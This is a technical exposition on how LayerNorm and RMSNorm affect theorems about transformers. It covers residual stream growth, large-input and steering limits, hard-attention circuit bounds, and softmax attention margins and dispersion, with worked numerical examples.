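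The gain can also make one token's vector larger than the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. In that layer, the first token's vector is concentrated on coordinates with large gains, so it has a larger norm after RMSNorm than the other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward layer amplifies it further, and its direction then stays almost the same across later layers and different texts.

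What triggers the spikes is less certain than where they start. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that they start in certain feed-forward layers, but argues that a premise of earlier explanations holds for only a few models. It argues instead that the value of one channel determines whether the layer produces a spike.

### Why the residual stream can keep growing

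In a pre-norm network, the residual stream after L layers is a sum:

x_L = x₀ + F₁(norm(x₀)) + F₂(norm(x₁)) + … + F_L(norm(x_{L−1}))

Each layer F takes a normalised vector as input, but the running sum in the residual stream is not itself normalised. If every layer added the same vector of length 10, the stream would grow by 10 in length at each layer, while every layer's input would still satisfy the same bound. The extra length has little effect on later layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction", although it affects the gradients during training.

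Massive activations persist for the same reason. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 attention and feed-forward blocks, Sun and colleagues found that block 14 adds the massive values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates.

For a trained network with fixed weights, the stream's length is still bounded, because each layer's input is bounded and so its output is too. If no layer can add a vector longer than B, the stream's length after L layers is at most ‖x₀‖ + LB, which is linear in depth. Exponential growth would require later layers to add longer and longer vectors.

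Kan and colleagues' results about unbounded growth concern training instead. They prove that without weight decay, the training problem has optimal solutions with arbitrarily large layer outputs. In a related experiment, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without weight decay. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Adding an RMSNorm to each block's output reduced the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved predictions.

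*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. Gemma 2 normalises layer outputs as well as inputs, which may explain its slower growth.

A theorem therefore has to specify whether it concerns the residual stream or the layer's input. Suppose a layer is proved to detect a feature whenever the stream's component in some direction is at least 10. In Llama-2-7B, ignoring the gain, normalisation turns a component of 10 into 14.4 if the stream has its average length of 44.3, but into 0.19 if it has the largest length that Gupta and colleagues recorded. Conversely, a bound on layer inputs does not directly apply to a sparse autoencoder that takes the stream before normalisation as its input.

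### Directions and neurons in GPT-2

The fixed length of normalised vectors is the basis for a claim that, in GPT-2, each direction in the residual stream has a single meaning for any one feed-forward layer. A feed-forward layer with ReLU divides its input space into regions and applies one affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in each. Without normalisation, a vector can cross from one region to another as it gets longer, so the same direction can turn on different neurons at different lengths.

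With LayerNorm in front and ε = 0, multiplying the stream vector by any positive number leaves the layer's input unchanged. The vector therefore stays in the same region. For a single neuron, the condition for firing is

cos θ > −c / (√d ‖u‖)

where θ is the angle between u and the stream vector, both with their means subtracted. With ‖u‖ = 1, c = −20 and d = 768, the neuron fires within 44 degrees of u, at any length. The argument doesn't depend on ReLU. GPT-2's GELU has no exact regions, but identical inputs to a layer still produce identical outputs.

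The claim is correct for a whole stream vector, apart from the small effect of ε, but not for one feature among many, which is the usual case. Suppose the stream has a component of 100 along u and a perpendicular remainder of length 100. The neuron computes 19.6 − 20 and stays off. Multiplying the whole vector by 1,000 changes nothing, but raising the component along u to 110 gives 20.5 − 20 and turns the neuron on. If the remainder then grows to 3,000, the neuron computes 1.0 − 20 and turns off again. Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to the stream change one component in this way, so they cannot assume that only the direction of the added vector matters.

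The claim also covers only the layer's output before it is added back to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update can rotate a short stream vector substantially but a long one only slightly. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns a vector of length 44 by 13 degrees and a vector of length 3,288 by 0.2 degrees. Two stream vectors with the same direction but different lengths can therefore give one layer identical inputs and the next layer different ones.

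A "single meaning" here is only a fixed response from one layer. The 44-degree cone around u contains a vast number of directions, and the texts that produce them may share no concept that a person would recognise.

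## Check theorems about very large inputs

Several well-known theorems describe what a network computes as an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, which changes the length of x but not its direction. The scaled inputs lie on a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. Text can't be scaled this way because each token has a fixed embedding, but images, measurements and a network's internal vectors can.

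### Confidence and linearity along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU classifiers become fully confident along almost every ray. The regions in which a ReLU network is affine are convex and finite in number. A ray that leaves a region can't come back to it, because convexity would put the stretch in between inside the region too. The ray therefore enters some last region and stays there. In that region, the logit (the score before softmax) of class k is

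fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to α, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have the same v in a region.

A network can approach its limiting behaviour before its inputs become very large. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiple was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). They note that the theorem requires an unbounded domain, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. This bound rules out the limit itself, but not behaviour close to it. When they projected the enlarged images back into that range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at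 least 98.7% of them.

The same argument about regions implies that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along each ray, but it doesn't give the distance at which this happens. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a rate for this convergence for two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent trains it in infinitesimally small steps from random weights. At distance t along a direction v, the network's slope differs from a constant β_v by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. The constants in this rate depend on the training data and on v, so the theorem doesn't give one distance that works for every direction.

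Xu and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary width and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. R² was always above 0.99. A network that has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues in a straight line with slope 2 beyond x = 1 would predict 19 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

### Where the proof fails

Both results need some quantity inside the network to keep growing with α. Suppose a layer computes αWx + b and a normalisation follows. As α grows, b and ε become negligible, and the normalised vector approaches norm(Wx), which depends on the direction of x but not on its length. The logit gap then approaches a finite number instead of growing.

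An example classifier has two classes, A and B, and a first layer that outputs (3α + 5, 4α). The logit gap in favour of B is twice the second output minus twice the first. The table compares this classifier with a version that applies RMSNorm, with gain 1 and ε = 0, to these outputs before computing the gap.

| α | Gap without RMSNorm | Confidence in B | Vector after RMSNorm | Gap with RMSNorm | Confidence in B |
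|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 0.0003 | (1.26, 0.63) | −1.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | (0.93, 1.06) | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 190 | 1.00 | (0.86, 1.12) | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| α → ∞ | ∞ | 1 | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Along another ray, where the first layer outputs (5, 4α), the normalised vector approaches (0, 1.41) and the confidence approaches 0.94 as α grows. The limit still exists, but it depends on the direction and need not be close to 1.

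Xu and colleagues' conclusion holds only trivially. The output becomes linear along the ray, but with slope 0, so the network no longer continues a trend from its training data.

After training, batch normalisation, which is common in image models, divides by a fixed number estimated from the training data (Than, 2025, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*). It is therefore affine, so it does not have this effect and the argument about regions still works. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute their divisor from the vector they are normalising, so the divisor grows as the vector grows.

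For the proof to fail, every path from the enlarged vector αx to the output must also pass through a normalisation. In a pre-norm network without a final normalisation, the residual stream carries αx directly to the output, so the logit gaps can grow as before.

### One LayerNorm in an infinitely wide network

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that if a network has at least one LayerNorm anywhere in it, its expected output after training stays bounded for every training set and every input. For fully connected networks without LayerNorm, there is a finite training set that makes the expected output grow without bound as the input moves away from the training data.

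The assumptions are strong. The network is infinitely wide and trained to convergence by gradient descent on the squared error. The expectation is over random initialisations. LayerNorm has no gain, bias or ε. The activation function must scale like a power of its input, as ReLU does, although an extension covers functions, such as GELU, that do so only for large inputs. The kernel matrix defined below must also be invertible.

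Under these assumptions, the expected output has an explicit formula:

E[f(x)] = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs and depends only on the architecture. Without LayerNorm, it grows with the length of x. If all the training inputs lie within 90 degrees of one another, the growing terms in the output cannot all cancel, so the output grows too.

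With LayerNorm, the layers after it no longer depend on the input's length. In the layers before it, activations still grow, but LayerNorm divides the gradients that reach them by a standard deviation that grows at the same rate. Θ(x, x) therefore never exceeds some constant C. With n training examples and a kernel matrix Θ(X, X) whose smallest eigenvalue is λ, it follows that

|E[f(x)]| ≤ max|y| · √(nC/λ)

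This is because the expected output is the dot product of a feature vector of length at most √C and a learned vector of length at most max|y| · √(n/λ). The paper's formula puts max|y| under the square root, which cannot be right for large targets, because doubling every target doubles the expected output but would raise that bound by only 41%.

The guarantee is loose. Since λ is never larger than C, the bound is at least √n times the largest training target. With 100 training examples, it allows predictions ten times as large as that target.

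The limit along a ray again depends on direction. When the network starts with a linear layer followed by LayerNorm, Ziomek and colleagues prove that Θ depends on the two inputs only through a modified cosine similarity. For one-dimensional inputs and the bias variance of 0.01 used in their experiments, this similarity is

S(x, x′) = (xx′ + 0.01) / √((x² + 0.01)(x′² + 0.01))

With a training point at x′ = 0.1, S is 0.774 at x = 1 and 0.714 at x = 10. S approaches 0.707 as x goes to infinity and −0.707 as x goes to minus infinity.

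Ziomek and colleagues also tested networks of finite width, with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. They trained these on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, with five random initialisations each. Beyond the training data, the networks without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with one LayerNorm quickly levelled off. The position of the LayerNorm made little difference. They also trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, where R² was 0.50 with LayerNorm and 0.31 without it.

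Levelling off can make extrapolation worse. The network without LayerNorm extrapolates better on the straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that predictions for some data should continue a linear trend.

### What the bound owes to training

Proposition 3.4 in the same paper shows that no such bound holds if we ignore how training chooses the weights. For any range we choose, some weights that minimise the training loss make LayerNorm behave almost like the identity over that range.

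A simplified version of the construction shows how. To pass a number z through LayerNorm, place it in the vector (K, z, −z, −K), where K is a large constant. The mean is zero and the variance is (K² + z²)/2. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by K/√2, the result is

Kz / √(K² + z²)

With K = 1,000, an input of 10 gives an output of 9.9995, so LayerNorm has almost no effect. An input of 1,000 gives 707, and an input of a million gives 999.9995. Increasing K can move the point where the output levels off beyond any fixed bound without changing the fit to the training data.

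Each network in this family is still bounded, here by K. The proposition shows only that no single bound covers them all. If a network's weights are known, a bound can be computed from them without any assumption about width or training. The infinite-width theorem also shows that training produces a network whose bound depends on the data, but only for the average of infinitely wide networks, not for a trained transformer.

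### Final normalisation bounds a transformer's predictions

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a fixed transformer's numerical output stays below some constant B for every input, provided the output is a continuous function of a vector that has just passed through LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The bound exists because normalisation limits the vector's length, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set is bounded. It holds whatever the width, depth, training or internal layers. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute any non-constant polynomial accurately over all real inputs.

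Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to infer a polynomial from example pairs (x, g(x)) in the prompt and predict its value at a new x, the query. As the query grew, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, whatever the examples were. In a pre-norm model with a linear embedding, this happens because the residual stream at the query is the embedding, which grows with x, plus layer outputs that stay bounded. As x grows, the final normalisation leaves only the direction of the embedding, so the predictions have one limit for large positive queries and another for large negative ones. The bound on the output alone doesn't explain this, since a bounded output could keep oscillating.

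The bound explains only part of the models' errors. The polynomials' coefficients ranged from −1 to 1 in training and over wider ranges in testing. For straight lines, the mean squared error of the standard model rose from 0.000009 on the training range to 27 when the range was ten times wider. A model trained without the final normalisation did no better, with an error of 36.

Internal normalisation also constrains that second model. The example values can affect the query position only through attention, which takes normalised vectors as input. If the query stays fixed while the example values grow, everything the layers add at the query position stays bounded, and so does the prediction. With a correct method, the prediction would grow in proportion to the example values. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler network with neither attention nor normalisation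 had an error of 42 in the same test.

### The largest logit gap

To check whether a theorem about full confidence says anything about a normalised network, we can compute the largest logit gap that its final layer allows. Let wₐ and w_b be the output vectors for tokens a and b. Multiply each coordinate of wₐ − w_b by the gain to get u, and let c be the dot product of wₐ − w_b with the normalisation's bias. By the same argument as for a neuron's pre-activation,

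|logit gap| ≤ √d ‖u‖ + |c|

If G is the largest such bound for token a against any other token, and the vocabulary has K tokens, the probability of a is at most

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−G))

The table applies this to a model of width 768 with 50,000 tokens and c = 0.

| Largest ‖u‖ | Largest gap G | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 0.99999995 |

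Normalisation therefore prevents exact certainty, but whether it prevents near-certainty depends on the output weights. To reach the 99.9% confidence that Hein and colleagues used, G must be at least 17.7 with 50,000 tokens and 9.1 with ten classes. If G is smaller, no input can produce that confidence. A larger G does not guarantee that any input can, because the direction that gives the largest gap may never occur.

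### GELU and its large-input limit

Some analyses replace GELU with ReLU so that a feed-forward layer becomes piecewise linear. GELU(x) equals xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Ziomek and colleagues show that GELU(cx)/c approaches ReLU(x) as c goes to infinity, so the replacement is another large-input limit.

| Pre-activation | GELU | ReLU | Difference | Relative to ReLU |
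|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.580 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 16% |
| 3 | 2.996 | 3.000 | 0.004 | 0.1% |

ReLU and GELU differ by at most 0.17, at a pre-activation of about 0.75, and the difference is the same at the corresponding negative value. At −0.75, for example, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives −0.170. This limit is therefore uniform, with an error of at most 0.17/c.

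The accuracy of replacing GELU with ReLU depends on the scale of the pre-activations, which is set by the weights after the normalisation. If the pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, only 0.3% of them are beyond 3 in either direction. Across a whole layer, the GELU and ReLU activation vectors then differ by about 18% of the ReLU vector's length. With weights five times larger, 55% of the pre-activations are beyond 3, and the difference falls to about 2%. A proof for the ReLU version applies to the original network only if it allows for this error.

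### Adding a large steering vector

Steering can move a network's internal vectors along a ray, even though no text would do so. It adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength s, to the residual stream vector x, so the next layer receives norm(x + sv). As s grows, this approaches norm(v), which does not depend on x.

Suppose the width is 768, v has length 1, and x has length 100 and is perpendicular to v. The last column of the table shows the pre-activation of the neuron from the earlier example, with unit weights along v and a constant of −20.

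| Strength s | Angle to v | Length contributed by x after normalisation | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 27.7 | −20.0 |
| 100 | 45° | 19.6 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.7° | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.6° | 0.3 | 7.7 |

Increasing the strength from 0 to 1,000 turns the neuron on, but another tenfold increase barely changes it. Than proves a general bound that fits this pattern. When LayerNorm's input changes by a small amount, its output changes by at most that amount divided by √(σ² + ε). At a strength of 1,000, σ is about 36, so normalisation shrinks a small change in x to at most 1/36 of its size.

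If the experimenter adds sv to every token, then for large s the text has almost no influence on the next attention layer's output. All tokens have nearly the same normalised vector and so nearly the same value vector, which means the weighted average of the value vectors barely depends on the attention weights. Later layers add only bounded vectors to the stream, so in the limit the final normalisation also returns norm(v), and the model makes the same prediction for every text.

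LayerNorm has one exception, which RMSNorm does not share. If all the coordinates of v are equal, subtracting the mean removes v, so adding it has no effect at any strength.

A theorem about points far along a ray may therefore describe a strongly steered network accurately but give little information about the same network on ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B, where the average residual stream vector has length 44, adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 4,400 puts the normalised vector within 0.6 degrees of v. There may be no text that brings it that close. An effect that appears only at such strengths shows what the layer does with v alone. To learn whether v plays the same role on ordinary text, the experimenter has to look for the effect at strengths that keep the normalised vectors near those that text produces, for instance by sweeping over s.

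Components that read the residual stream before normalisation behave differently under steering. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies in full to a small ReLU classifier trained on unnormalised residual stream vectors, for example to detect false statements. As s grows, the classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction, even though the model's own layers have stopped responding to the increase.

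## Check theorems about hard attention

Hard attention has two versions, which differ only when several tokens tie for the highest score. Unique-hard attention attends to only one of them, usually the leftmost. Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, gives them all equal weight, and softmax approaches this version as the temperature falls to zero. A trained softmax head has finite margins between its scores, so a theorem about either version describes it only approximately, if at all. Normalisation limits the scores and therefore the margins.

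### Circuit bounds

Many theorems about hard attention compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so a problem on strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. In the class AC⁰, the circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, have a fixed depth, and grow at most polynomially with the input length. TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1.

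*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) describes what each version can compute. Unique-hard attention stays within AC⁰, so it cannot decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. Average-hard attention can decide this by averaging over all positions, but with floating-point numbers it stays within TC⁰. With exact fractions and unrealistically powerful embeddings, it can recognise every language, so the TC⁰ bound depends on the number format as well as on saturation. The paper's model allows any operation on a single token's vector if the output's size in bits is at most a constant multiple of the input's. LayerNorm and RMSNorm in rounded arithmetic meet that condition.

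The TC⁰ bound no longer requires saturated attention. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves it for softmax transformers that use O(log n) bits per number on inputs of n tokens. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a later proof tightened the result by showing that a very fast algorithm can describe the circuits. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to softmax transformers with polynomially many bits per number, and that proof covers LayerNorm if ε is positive. Chiang's result for average-hard attention with exact arithmetic excludes LayerNorm because it represents every number as a ratio of two integers, and the square root in LayerNorm is usually irrational.

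For a normalised softmax network, the right citation is the log-precision or polynomial-precision theorem. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most researchers assume, such a network cannot evaluate every Boolean formula in a single pass. But this guarantee still concerns the limit as inputs grow longer. A large enough lookup table can evaluate all formulas of up to 1,000 symbols, so the theorem doesn't rule out a particular model that does the same.

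Hard attention also makes some verification problems solvable. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, review a method that converts a unique-hard transformer with causal masking and no position embeddings into a finite automaton. An algorithm can then decide whether two such transformers accept the same strings. For average-hard attention, no algorithm can decide in general whether a transformer accepts at least one string. Lin and Barcelo add that it is unclear how well either version approximates softmax. For example, softmax transformers can decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which unique-hard ones can't do. Without an error bound, we therefore can't use an automaton extracted from the hard version of a network to prove anything about the softmax version.

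### Averaging heads

Averaging uniformly over all tokens needs no limit, because softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n at any temperature if their scores are equal. A query matrix of zeros makes the scores equal, and LayerNorm allows another way. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, point out that a query along (1, 1, …, 1) gives every token a score of zero, because LayerNorm's outputs, before gain and bias, have no component in that direction. They trained a one-layer transformer to find the most common token in a sequence, and it needed three times as many training steps when LayerNorm didn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm never subtracts the mean, so it doesn't provide this second way to make the scores equal.

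Trained heads rarely give two tokens exactly the same score. Two tokens with scores of 3.0 and 2.9 get weights of 0.525 and 0.475, so the head roughly averages them. In the hard-attention limit, at zero temperature, the weights become 1 and 0, so the head copies the first token instead.

### Turn the limit into a margin

Suppose one token's score exceeds those of the other N − 1 tokens by at least g. Each of the others then has at most e^(−g) times its weight, so

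top weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−g))

For the top weight to be at least p whatever the other scores are, g must be at least

ln(N − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.99, the second term is 4.6. The first term is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000, so the required margins are 11.5 and 16.4. Multiplying the length by 128 adds only 4.9 to the required margin, but a head whose margin stays at 11.5 may lose most of its sharpness as the length increases.

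Su and Liu give a bound on the head's output. If the selected token i has a margin of at least δ, then

‖output − vᵢ‖ ≤ D (N − 1) exp(−δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance between vᵢ and any other value vector. The output differs from vᵢ by a weighted sum of the differences vⱼ − vᵢ. Each difference has length at most D, and the weights in the sum add up to at most (N − 1) exp(−δ/τ). To guarantee an error of at most 1% of D, δ/τ must again be at least 11.5 for 1,000 tokens and 16.4 for 128,000. Since their scores lack the division by √dₕ, a head of size 128 needs a δ of 130 for 1,000 tokens, because τ is 11.3.

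Normalisation gives an upper bound on D without any data. Any bias cancels in the difference between two value vectors, so D is at most 2√d times the spectral norm of the value matrix with the gains multiplied in. At width d = 768 and a spectral norm of 1, the bound is 55.4.

The error can never exceed D, because the output is an average of the value vectors. The bound exceeds D, and is therefore useless, when δ/τ is below ln(N − 1). With r = (N − 1) exp(−δ/τ), the same argument gives the tighter bound D · r/(1 + r), which is always below D.

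Some patterns of scores need a much smaller margin. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) consider scores that fall by at least γ with each position further from the best token. The error is then at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, for any sequence length. With γ = 6, the error is at most about 1% of the largest value. But a token 999 positions away must then score at least 5,994 below the best one, which a dot product of normalised vectors can reach only with very large weights. Normalisation does not limit a position penalty added after the dot product, such as ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance.

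### When softmax is close enough

Rounding can make softmax equal to average-hard attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, notes that this happens once exp(−g/τ) rounds to zero, where g is the margin and τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, this requires a margin of about 17.3 in float16 and about 104 in 32-bit arithmetic.

A computation with true and false values can tolerate larger errors. *The Transformer Cookbook* scales queries until the margin is at least ln(8N), which keeps the combined weight of the other tokens below 1/8. The required margin is 9.0 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for 128,000. A feed-forward layer can then restore exact values. Yang and colleagues construct one that maps values of at most 1/4 to 0 and values of at least 3/4 to 1.

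In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) tested a finite approximation of this kind. They compiled a program into the weights of a transformer that solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The transformer works step by step, approximates hard attention with a sharpness setting of 20, and has no normalisation. It correctly answered all 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas, with up to 20 variables and about 350 tokens of input. Their analysis also shows that softmax errors prevent one fixed set of weights from solving ever larger formulas.

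### The polyhedral cells

In Su and Liu's cell theorem, the keys are fixed and the query q varies. At zero temperature, the head copies token j wherever q · kⱼ is at least as large as q · kₗ for every other token l. Each inequality divides the query space along a flat boundary through the origin, so the cells are cones with flat sides, and increasing the magnitude of q never moves it into another cell.

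They identify this partition as a power diagram, which assigns each point to the site with the smallest weighted distance. Here the sites are the keys, and the distance is ‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q · kⱼ. Since ‖q‖² is the same for every key, the key with the highest score has the smallest distance.

Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so the cells are exact at every temperature, and a claim about which token ranks first needs no margin. Proving that this token stays first when the input changes still requires a separate certificate.

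The claim that the output equals vᵢ holds only approximately, with the error bound above. The same is true of the claim that the output stays constant inside a cell. Moving the query by a small distance changes the output by at most

(2DK/τ)(N − 1) exp(−δ/τ)

times that distance, where K is the largest distance between the selected key and any other. With query-key normalisation, a head size of 128 and gains of 1, K is at most 22.6 and τ is 11.3, so 2DK/τ is at most 4D. For 1,000 tokens and a δ/τ of 11.5, the output moves by at most 0.04D for each unit that the query moves. The query itself has length 11.3.

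Counts of linear regions hold only in the zero-temperature limit, because at any positive temperature there are generally no linear regions, however large the margin. In the limit, a layer with H heads and N tokens has at most N^H combinations of selected tokens, or about 5 × 10²¹ for 8 heads and 512 tokens. Over L layers of width d, the maximum number of regions grows as N to the power L · min(H, d − 1).

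Su and Liu's exact multi-layer model omits normalisation, but their cell theorem for one head and its error bounds still apply to a normalised network, because they start from given queries, keys and values, however the network computed them. RMSNorm also keeps the cell boundaries flat in the residual stream, provided the keys stay fixed and there are no biases, because dividing the vector by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest. A LayerNorm bias generally curves the boundaries, because the comparison between two scores then includes a constant multiplied by √(σ² + ε), where σ depends on the vector.

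The region counts don't carry over, because a network with normalisation between its layers is generally not piecewise linear, even at zero temperature.

In the zero-temperature limit, ordinary attention outputs the value of the highest-scoring token. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, incorrectly state that the output becomes the maximum of score plus value over all tokens, so that a stack of layers searches for the best path between tokens. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 10, attention outputs 1, whereas the maximum of score plus value is 10. Su and Liu obtain a limit that combines scores and values, but only for an artificial family of values that changes with the temperature.

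### Longer inputs spread attention

An opposing theorem shows that softmax cannot stay sharp on ever longer inputs if its scores are bounded. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion. Suppose all n scores lie between m and M. The numerator of any softmax weight is at most exp(M/τ), and the denominator is at least n · exp(m/τ), so

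weight ≤ exp((M − m)/τ) / n

With the spread M − m and the temperature fixed, every weight goes to zero as n grows.

They then prove that the scores in a transformer are bounded if the vocabulary is finite and every layer is continuous. The possible token embeddings lie in a closed, bounded set. Continuous functions map closed, bounded sets to closed, bounded sets, and attention only averages vectors, so the inputs to every layer are bounded, and so are the scores. LayerNorm and RMSNorm with a positive ε are continuous, so the theorem covers them. Normalization also makes the bound easier to compute, because the largest score can then be calculated from one layer's weights.

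Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head, without normalisation, to report the class of the largest item in sets of 5 to 16 items. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384. Dispersion is probably not the only cause of this fall. The researchers drew the items' sizes at random between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two largest shrinks from 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384, and the head also has to distinguish between items that are closer in size.

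They also lowered the temperature when the weights were spread out, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items. But setting the temperature to zero in a trained model can reduce accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Replacing softmax with hard attention may therefore produce a worse model than the one under study.

Dispersion is also a guarantee proved in a limit, so it needs the same check. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B had score spreads from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. At that length, a spread of 5.7 limits any attention weight to 0.07, but a spread of 14.8 allows a weight of 0.998. If the largest spread stayed the same at 128,000 tokens, it would still allow a weight of 0.95.

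A related result, which Yang and colleagues credit to Hahn, limits how much one input symbol can affect a softmax transformer. Replacing one symbol changes any output by at most a constant divided by the input length n, provided that the weights are fixed, the position embeddings are bounded, and no other operation magnifies a change by more than a constant factor. LayerNorm without ε violates the magnification condition. With an ε of 0.00001, LayerNorm satisfies it but can still magnify a change by a factor of 316 before the gain is applied.

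Yang and colleagues get around this result in two other ways. They either lower the temperature as the input grows or use position embeddings that grow with the input. With the first method, softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer without changing its weights, at a temperature not much lower than the smallest score gap. Their constructions leave out normalisation, which would cap the magnitude of the position embeddings, so the second proof doesn't transfer directly to a pre-norm network.

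### Query-key normalisation at head size 128

With query-key normalisation, a head size of 128 and gains of 1, every score lies between −11.3 and 11.3. The table shows the weight of a token with the highest possible score. In the third column, all the other tokens score 0. In the last, their keys point in random directions, so their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

| Tokens | Margin that guarantees a weight of 0.99 | Weight if others score 0 | Weight if others are random |
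|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 128,000 | 16.4 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A key scores 11.3 only if it points in exactly the same direction as the query. At an angle of 45 degrees it scores 8.0. If all the other tokens score 0, its attention weight is then 0.75 among 1,000 tokens and 0.02 among 128,000.

These figures still allow such a head to concentrate its attention at 128,000 tokens, because the other tokens can score below 0 and the largest possible margin is 22.6. If the others all scored −5.1 or less, the best token would have a weight of at least 0.99. Their keys would all have to point more than 116 degrees away from the query, which is practically impossible for random directions but could happen if the keys share a large common component. In the worst-case set, dispersion forces the top weight below one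 half only beyond about 6.7 billion tokens.

The learned gains can also restore sharpness. If the other tokens score 0, a token needs a score of 16.4 to receive a weight of 0.99 among 128,000 tokens. That is 1.45 times the bound for gains of 1, so query and key gains of just over 1.2 each are enough. Without query-key normalisation, larger query and key matrices can also restore sharpness. Checking whether a hard-attention theorem applies to a normalised head therefore requires the gains or matrices, the text length, and the scores of the competing tokens.

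### Scale the scores with length

Some models multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the number of tokens, which removes dispersion's assumption of bounded scores. Scalable-Softmax, which *TabICLv2* (2026) describes, uses the factor s · ln n, where s is learned. If all the other tokens score g below the best one, its weight becomes

1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sg))

As n grows, this approaches 1 if sg is above 1 and 0 if sg is below 1. With sg = 1.5, the weight is 0.97 for 1,000 tokens and 0.997 for 128,000. With sg = 0.5, it falls from 0.03 to 0.003 over the same range. Suppose the head in the table uses an s that leaves its scores unchanged at 1,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, its scores are multiplied by 1.7, which raises the weight from 0.39 to 0.999.

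The factor that a head needs depends on how many tokens score close to the best one. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that the factor only has to grow faster than √(ln n) when the scores are independent and normally distributed. When the gaps at the top stay the same size as the input grows, the critical factor is about ln n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, unify these two laws and a third with (ln n)². They derive the critical factor from the number of tokens within each distance of the top score, and one can do the same for a recorded row of scores.

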